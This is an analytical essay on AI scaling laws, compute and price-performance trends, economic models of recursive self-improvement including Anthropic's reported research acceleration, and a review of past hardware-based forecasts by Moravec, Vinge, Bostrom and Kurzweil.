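The first term is a floor on the loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers split it optimally between model size and data, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.15). A tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, but the total loss falls by a much smaller percentage.

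| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 0.24 | 1.93 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.12 | 1.81 |

Under the 2020 formula, halving the loss takes a million times as much computation. Under the 2022 formula, the answer again depends on whether loss is measured from zero or from the floor. Halving the part above the floor takes about 90 times as much computation, but halving the total from 1.93 is impossible because the result would be below the floor.

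Neither formula shows what a model can do. A fall in loss from 1.93 to 1.86 might come from slightly better guesses about punctuation or from a new ability to follow a proof. To find out, researchers have to test the models on tasks.

### Benchmark scores and time horizons

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. They applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks without assuming anything about the effect of computing power. They then compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the developer had used the same training method throughout. The score S rose with the logarithm of training compute:

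S = 0.168 × ln(C) + b

Here b depends on the quality of the algorithms. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.39 to the score, which is a little over a third of GPT-5's 1.05-point lead over GPT-4.

Ho and colleagues also related these scores to METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. With H for the horizon in minutes, their best fit was

H = e^(3.69 × S − 4.58)

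Substituting the first equation into the second gives H proportional to C^(3.69 × 0.168), or C^0.62, so ten times as much training compute gives a horizon about four times as long. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce linear or exponential growth in capabilities. According to these fits, it produces linear growth in the score and exponential growth in the horizon.

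The exponent of 0.168 is uncertain, because the three Llama generations gave values from 0.12 to 0.20. The horizon's exponent could therefore be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.74. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated the horizon's exponent more directly, at about 0.45, by comparing models within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. However, many of the horizons it used were inferred from benchmark scores instead of measured.

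These exponents are about ten times as large as the one in the 2020 scaling law. This may be partly because long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. In LeCun's formula, a model with error rate e per step has a (1 − e)^n chance of completing n steps without error. That chance falls to one half when n is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time. On this simple account, however, an exponent of 0.45 requires the error rate per step to fall by about 65% for every tenfold increase in computation. Prediction loss falls by far less, so a forecaster cannot simply infer one from the other.

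Computing power was only part of what raised the scores. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 a year. Better algorithms could have supplied roughly 0.30 of that with training compute held fixed. They estimate that the computation needed for a given score fell sixfold a year, but estimates based on the three Llama generations range from no improvement to 50-fold. Scores rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. This acceleration began several months before companies released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues think these models probably explain why a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

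*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) is less optimistic about reasoning models. In its model, the abilities gained from larger models and more data have already levelled off, and reasoning kept the overall trend going for a while. It argues that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as an exponential. Data from later in 2026 show no plateau yet, although METR's tasks became too easy to measure the longest horizons reliably.

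### What a slowdown in computing power would do

Whitfill and colleagues also estimate what happens when computing power grows more slowly. In their model, developers raise the time horizon by using some computing power to train models and some to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. New algorithms may become harder to find, but if the computation for experiments grows exponentially, the efficiency of algorithms eventually does too. They cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency at OpenAI grows 0.95 times as fast as the computation for experiments, ignoring any limit from the number of researchers.

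Suppose that computation for training and for experiments grows at the same rate. The combined exponent is then

0.45 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89 before rounding the 0.45

so the horizon grows almost in proportion to total research computation. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when Whitfill and colleagues found that the two had grown at nearly the same rate.

The table shows how long the horizon would take to double, calculated as T/α, at three rates of growth in computing power. The first is the recent growth in training compute for leading language models. The second assumes that spending stays fixed while the price-performance of AI chips keeps doubling every 2.5 years. The third includes only the threefold gain over twelve years that Dally's breakdown attributes to the manufacturing process.

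| Source of growth | Computing power doubles every | Horizon doubles, algorithms fixed (α = 0.45) | Horizon doubles, algorithms improving (α = 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent training compute | 5.2 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Cheaper hardware only | 2.5 years | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Manufacturing process only | 7.6 years | 17 years | 8.5 years |

The six months in the top row are close to METR's doubling time of 196 days since 2019. But METR's estimate since 2024 is 89 days, which is shorter than the model predicts for this growth in compute. The lower rows are hypothetical, because nobody has observed how algorithms improve when spending on computation stops growing.

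Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections, in which growth in its computing power slows from about 2028. The model projects that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher success rates because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

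The relationship between computation and horizon levelled off slightly among the largest models tested. Allowing for this made a one-week horizon arrive seven years late instead of two. On the other hand, the model assumes that computing power limits research on algorithms, so it excludes the possibility of AI researchers speeding up progress without more computing power. Adding human researchers makes little difference. Halving growth in computing power then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

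Events have not yet tested these forecasts, because training compute was still growing about fivefold a year in late 2026.

### Ord's argument about cost

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks charts of AI progress hide how much computing power it takes. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each step brought a noticeable improvement, but in most fields people would expect one from 70 times the resources. Ord finds the smoothness of scaling laws impressive, but he calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

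He argues that better algorithms do not remove the problem. They may cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, but each improvement still takes many times as much computation as the last. He adds that the human brain learns from far less text than language models do, so a method with much better returns must be possible.

The same applies to computation at the time of use. OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1 shows accuracy on mathematics problems rising steadily with thinking time, but the axis for computation is logarithmic. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a common model in which developers can trade one kind of computation for the other, so that twice as much training makes up for half as much thinking. If so, longer thinking has the same diminishing returns as longer training.

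OpenAI's o3 needed 172 times as much computation to raise its score on Chollet's visual puzzles from 76% to 88%, so each tenfold increase added about five percentage points. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a person would solve such a puzzle for less than five dollars. According to a summary of his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the cost of using AI agents may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

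Ord's argument describes costs at a given level of technology, and those costs have been falling quickly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a unit of AI output fell by 90% in 18 months, although it predicts that total spending will keep rising. Genewein and colleagues report two newer estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is falling, one of five- to tenfold a year and the other of 13-fold. Competition between sellers caused some of the fall in prices, so computation per task has probably fallen more slowly.

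Suppose each further improvement takes ten times as much computation, and better hardware and algorithms make each dollar of computation ten times as effective every year. A company could then afford one improvement every year without increasing its budget. Performance can therefore improve steadily even if the computation required grows exponentially, as long as efficiency does too. If efficiency gains slow down, the company has to spend more or wait longer for each improvement.

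### Thresholds and economic value

The main reply to Ord is that a small improvement in a score can make a large practical difference. A program that gets 98% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 13% of the time and may be useless, but one that gets 99.9% right succeeds 90% of the time and may be worth paying for. Ord accepts that economic value may rise much faster than technical scores, which would explain why companies keep buying more computing power.

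Felten's simple model in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. Each correct decision is worth R and each wrong one W. If a fraction e of the decisions is wrong, the average value is

R − e × (R − W)

Nobody gains by using a machine that makes more mistakes than people do. Once the machine becomes more accurate than people, halving its error rate from the human level brings half of all the possible gain. If people are wrong 4% of the time, a machine that is wrong 2% of the time already provides half the benefit of a perfect one. The value of automating a single task therefore rises quickly and then levels off. For value to keep growing exponentially, machines have to keep surpassing human accuracy in new and more valuable tasks.

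Some tasks are worth almost nothing until they are complete. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, but its writer was unsure whether this happens. By late 2026 there was some evidence that it does. Genewein and colleagues list AI results including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. They say such work is possible only at steep cost. However, they don't give the cost of each result or the number of expensive attempts that failed, so their list can't be used to work out how value rises with computing power.

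The Epoch Capabilities Index also kept rising, by 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, that is roughly 0.68 a year, almost exactly the pace they found after April 2024. The index has not shown the slowdown Ord expected in early 2026, when he predicted "a bit of slowdown this year" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. But the index does not account for cost, and Ord had also predicted that METR's time horizons might keep rising because developers spent more on each attempt. Anthropic's spending on computing grew about fourfold a year over the same period, which fits his view that steady gains have so far come with exponentially rising spending.

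That spending shows that companies and investors expect large returns, though they could be wrong. Demand can change after a threshold is reached, as it did in chess. According to Thompson and colleagues, the hardware behind the best chess programs grew more expensive until Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997. After Deep Blue beat the world champion, programs kept getting stronger, but their developers chose cheaper computers.

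## Whether AI that improves AI restores exponential growth

Many forecasts of runaway machine intelligence are now based not on shrinking transistors but on the idea that once AI can do AI research, each improvement will speed up the search for the next. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

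AI developers now call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found, in a note for METR (2026), that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for research that runs without humans. They and seven other economists therefore ask more narrowly, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whether AI progress would keep speeding up if developers stopped adding people and chips. They call such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration. It does not follow from Good's premise, because ideas may get harder to find, or the research may have to wait for something other than ideas.

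### A loop that starts from Moore's law

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an argument that Moore's law would lead to a singularity, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, condensed it into a few lines. Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's version and considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity.

Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI programs as capable as those engineers then take over the work. The first doubling still takes two years. After that the programs run on computers twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The total is

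2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into the four years after AI reaches human level, or three years if the first doubling takes 18 months. Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration instead of the slowdown most people expect.

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling in semiconductors has taken about 14% more research than the last. But the programs work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one still takes 57% as long as the one before, and the total time rises only from 4 years to 4.7.

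The assumption that research speed is the only bottleneck matters far more. Suppose that making and testing chips takes 3 of the first 24 months, and that faster AI cannot shorten this work. The doublings then take 24, 13.5, 8.25 and 5.6 months. Growth approaches an exponential with a doubling time of three months instead of becoming infinite, and the first ten years bring 26 doublings instead of five. If every doubling also needs a factory that takes two years to build, the doubling time never falls below two years, however fast the AI is.

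### Diminishing returns and the parameter r

More recent versions of the argument assume the chips stay the same, so they don't depend on factories making better ones. Better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms. Shrinking transistors supplied the chips but play no further part in this loop.

Whether it accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers express this with a parameter r, the number of times that AI performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With A for performance, here the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do in a year, and R for all the research done so far,

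A = k × R^r

where k is a constant. To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. The time needed for a doubling therefore changes each time by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is hyperbolic. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the growth rate falls. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

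For semiconductors, a 14% rise per doubling corresponds to an r of about 5, far above the threshold. But the threshold applies only when AI does the research, and people designed these chips.

For algorithms, r is much less certain. When research input grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that rate. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of 1, the threshold. But they also cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year and another that small models improve only 1.5-fold. If research input still triples, r would be 2.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

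Other estimates span a similarly wide range. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of 1.2 for AI software and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values imply if AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and the first doubling takes a year.

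| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long as the last | about 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 years |

These estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers everything from stagnation to an explosion, so they cannot settle the argument. Exponential growth is the model's least likely outcome, because it needs r to stay at exactly 1.

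### What could hold the loop back

AI research requires experiments as well as thought, and the simple model leaves out the chips that experiments need. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Another estimate is that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

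If companies divide their budgets sensibly, that third also roughly measures how much research depends on thinking. Doubling the thinking without adding experiments would then multiply research output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, and the threshold for r would rise from 1 to 3. Better algorithms might partly offset this by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. But if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models, larger experiments may use up the saving. Nobody has good data on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

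Some algorithmic improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. Past that limit, even an automated laboratory with good ideas would need more chips to make its models more capable.

AI may also improve only the parts of research that suit it. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They think AI is most likely to speed up work that a computer can check easily, such as making a trained model run more efficiently. They also find it plausible that AI could rapidly get better at research benchmarks without getting much better at most other jobs.

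Genewein and colleagues consider checking results one of the most plausible practical barriers to AI improving AI. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules always determine who has won. An AI that redesigns AI often has no such clear test of success, so its progress might stall or it might reinforce its own mistakes.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to neuroscience, made a more general objection in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He argued that a computer that could design faster computers would speed up progress for a while, but there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, and we would just reach those limits a bit sooner.

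Hawkins is right that this rules out infinite growth, and Hutter agrees that physics probably does. But "a bit sooner" could be a long time. The estimate that chips are about 38 years from Landauer's limit on energy efficiency assumes that efficiency keeps doubling at the present pace. If the doublings sped up as in Yudkowsky's argument, chips would reach the limit in less than six years. Limits also apply to each piece of software separately. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a low-level routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can double in efficiency only once more.

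### Growth with diminishing returns

An r below 1 does not rule out hyperbolic growth if AI also pays for more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu made this argument in 2023, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, using standard economic models in which ideas get harder to find. A stripped-down version needs only one equation. Let L be the number of AI workers, A the output of each, and s the share of output that goes into building more of them, with prices held constant:

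dL/dt = s × A × L

If A stays constant, L grows exponentially. But if a larger workforce also does more research, A rises too, and the growth rate s × A rises with it. Suppose that A grows as L^r. Then

dL/dt = s × L^(1 + r)

The exponent is above 1 for any positive r, so growth is hyperbolic even if r is only 0.1. With a fixed number of chips, hyperbolic growth required r to be above 1, because better algorithms were the only source of additional workers. Here the workers' output also pays for more chips, which can run more workers.

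The result depends on AI being able to do essentially all the work in the economy, including building chip factories and power stations. It also assumes that nothing else runs short. If land, minerals or some other fixed resource makes output grow only as L^0.9, r has to be above 0.1, and a tighter shortage raises that threshold further. Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons to demand strong evidence for a singularity, though not as a decisive one, and a model that assumes full automation does not provide that evidence.

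Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, progress in one field of research raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Together, the two loops can produce explosive growth even if neither could alone. The economic loop is slower, however, because people have to sell the output and build the factories.

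### How strong the loop was in 2026

The models above describe research that AI has already taken over. To find out how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work, Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's data, gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, making algorithms 15% better takes 15% more cumulative research. Once companies stop adding people and chips, progress will therefore slow unless a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15%.

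They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, a little over half the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

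Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling comes to only 4.4% per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, it falls to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would exceed. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration a first draft and write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

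The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With a threshold of 15%, each point on the index would now add only 1.5 to 3% to research effort. He argues that OpenAI's own data show a weak loop, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. He still expects very rapid progress, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

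The companies' own figures mostly measure research activity, not how many useful discoveries it produces. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring useful output. Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

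### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

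A difference of 0.03 matters here because Anthropic plans to have stricter protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

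METR's wider study found that Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this estimate is quite uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Infobae reports that METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

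METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR says the growth of training compute did not speed up, but Anthropic's computing still grew quickly throughout. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, object that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The study therefore cannot show that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, which a self-sustaining loop requires.

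Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the new model was less than about four and a half points better than Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In interviews, researchers said they used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

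METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the company's heavy redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Salvaggio notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when a story of accelerating progress was worth a lot of money. But Anthropic states in its filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, an admission that brings obligations.

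Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures of AI capability and found one on three of them, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the earlier one. A new method had apparently raised the pace without any need for AI to improve itself, so one year of faster progress is limited evidence of self-improvement. Anthropic's acceleration could be another one-time increase, in which case progress will continue at about twice the old rate. If AI's contribution to its own improvement is driving the acceleration, the pace should rise again as the models get better.

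## How forecasts built on hardware trends have fared

Some older forecasts of machine intelligence, based on the price of computing, have reached their target dates, while those based on self-improving AI are too new to test. Each older forecast combines a prediction about hardware with one about intelligence. Either prediction can be right when the other is wrong, so they need separate checks.

### What the forecasters wrote

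In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He wrote that, if the trend continued, a 10-million-dollar supercomputer would match that before 2010 and a 1,000-dollar personal computer would do so by 2030. People sometimes credit him with predicting human-level machines by 2010, but he expected those later. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's opening, in which he says he believes robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", or by about 2038.

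The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. In 2017 Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, that could perform 11 trillion operations per second.

Moravec had made an even bolder proposal in 1974, when he estimated that the brain performs only 10¹² operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million microprocessors. Nobody funded the project, so his forecast was never properly tested.

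Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) predicted a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040. It also predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots, with about the mental ability of a lizard, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Moravec thought these robots would need 5,000 MIPS. Ordinary desktop processors were well past that by 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot. This is evidence against his view that ability keeps pace with hardware. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner released in 2002, succeeded with far less computing power by turning round when it bumped into furniture.

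Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the trend in hardware. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same range. The thirty years ended in 2023 without such an intelligence, but 2030 has not yet passed.

Bostrom's hardware forecast was accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit reached 10¹⁷ in 2018, both within the ranges he had given. Speed had doubled about every 15 months from his starting point in 1997, midway between the two doubling times he had assumed.

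Bostrom did less well on software. He guessed that neuroscientists might work out the brain's learning rules by 2012, but they did not. He also thought that backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of weights.

In a set of questions and answers about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and set the singularity at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasoning for 2045. He expected that by the early 2030s, the computing power produced each year would roughly equal that of all living human brains. He did not think this disruptive enough to call a singularity, so he placed the singularity in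 the mid-2040s, when annual production would be a billion times larger. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the change would be profound at a billion times human capacity but not when production first equals human capacity. With a threshold of a thousand times, the same argument would give an earlier date.

| Forecast | Hardware premise | Predicted result | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
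| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | Robots with human intelligence common by about 2038 | Hardware early; result not yet due |
| Vinge, 1993 | Past progress in hardware continues | Greater-than-human intelligence by 2023, or 2030 at the latest | First date missed; second still open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ in 2004–2008 and 10¹⁷ in 2015–2024 | A case for superintelligence by about 2033 | Hardware on time; neuroscience late; result not yet due |
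| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 before 2030 | Chore robots by 2010; human-level robots by 2040 | Hardware roughly on time; chore robots missed; 2040 not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by 2020–2023 | Human level by 2029; singularity in 2045 | Hardware late; results not yet due |

### What 1,000 dollars buys

Kurzweil's formula gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars in 2026. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card is a convenient check because its list price was 999 dollars at its launch in January 2025, although that excludes the computer it needs. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, gives speeds for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, that include the gain from skipping zeros. It lists the chip's price as 30,603 dollars in early 2024 or before.

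| Chip | Number format | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 1,800-fold |
| RTX 5080 | 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 110-fold |
| RTX 5080 | 4-bit, skipping zeros | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 56-fold |
| H100 | 16-bit, skipping zeros | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 1,500-fold |
| H100 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 780-fold |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row. Kurzweil did mean the simple calculations of neural networks, so the 4-bit figures are arguably the right ones, but even the best of them is 56 times lower than the formula predicts. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.5 years, 1,000 dollars will buy 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations per second in about 2042, and as many 32-bit operations about ten years later. In the main text of his book, Kurzweil is more cautious than in the appendix, where the formula appears, and expects 10¹⁷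 only in the early 2030s. With a doubling every 2.5 years, 1,000 dollars would buy only about a sixteenth of that in 2032, even counting 4-bit operations.

Kurzweil's later figures also fall short of the formula. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. The formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023. Honigmann, who reviewed the sequel for the Spectator, gives 12 million computations per second per dollar for 2005 and 48 billion for the present, a 4,000-fold gain. In a talk, Kurzweil used 130 billion for a Google computer, which is consistent with the 11,200-fold gain. That comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ computations per second for 1,000 dollars, a level the formula gives for 2017.

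The upward bend has largely gone too. In 2005 Kurzweil described growth in computing as doubly exponential, but in the sequel he describes the main chart as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review on a private blog, calculates an average doubling time of 18.4 months over 80 years of the chart and notes that the best price-performance hardly improved between 1978 and 1988. The 11,200-fold gain since 2005 works out at a doubling every 16 months, which is slightly faster than the average but slower than the 12 months the formula had predicted. The last two points on the chart are Google chips that customers can only rent, so Kurzweil had to estimate their purchase price.

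He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". That claim is easier to maintain now because, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, his new book puts the brain at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, down from 10¹⁶ in 2005. At one doubling every 2.5 years, a hundredfold cut in the requirement means hardware meets it almost 17 years sooner. The RTX 5080 reaches nine times the new figure in 4-bit operations and a little over half of it in 32-bit operations. The lower estimate may well be better, since Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. Even so, the clear prediction of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars by 2023 was wrong.

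In the 1990s Moravec raised his own estimate to 10¹⁴ and predicted that a 1,000-dollar machine would reach it before 2030, which looks about right. The 32-bit row is the fair comparison because he described an instruction as a basic task such as adding two 10-digit numbers, which takes slightly more than 32 bits. He was also more cautious about the trend. In 1999 he believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, yet he allowed 30 or 40 years for a millionfold gain, which would take only 20 years at that rate.

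### Progress towards human level by 2029

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that AI will match people at every human ability by 2029. That is much harder than passing the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and decides which is which. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass such a test by 2029.

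In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version of the Turing test. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. The bet has stricter rules, with three judges who interview each candidate for two hours, so this result does not settle it. Kurzweil still has a good chance of winning, because the models have improved a great deal since that test.

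The broader prediction is further from coming true. OpenAI's agents have succeeded in mathematics and programming, but in October 2026 they still failed at about half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. AI is even further behind in physical work.

Moravec predicted this order. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He described computing power as a flood that would cover the peaks within about fifty years. Machines can now prove theorems and do much of programming, but they still struggle with housework. Language models have done better at conversation than his order would suggest, since he placed social interaction among the last abilities machines would match.

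He said he would be proved wrong if researchers eventually found human or animal skills that robots could not acquire even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. A single H100 already has several times the computing power he estimated for the brain (10¹⁴), yet no robot can do housework as well as a person. This counts against him, but it doesn't show that robots lack some principle beyond computing power. His estimate may be too low, and robots also lack training data, because people have not spent decades uploading records of hand movements as they have with text.

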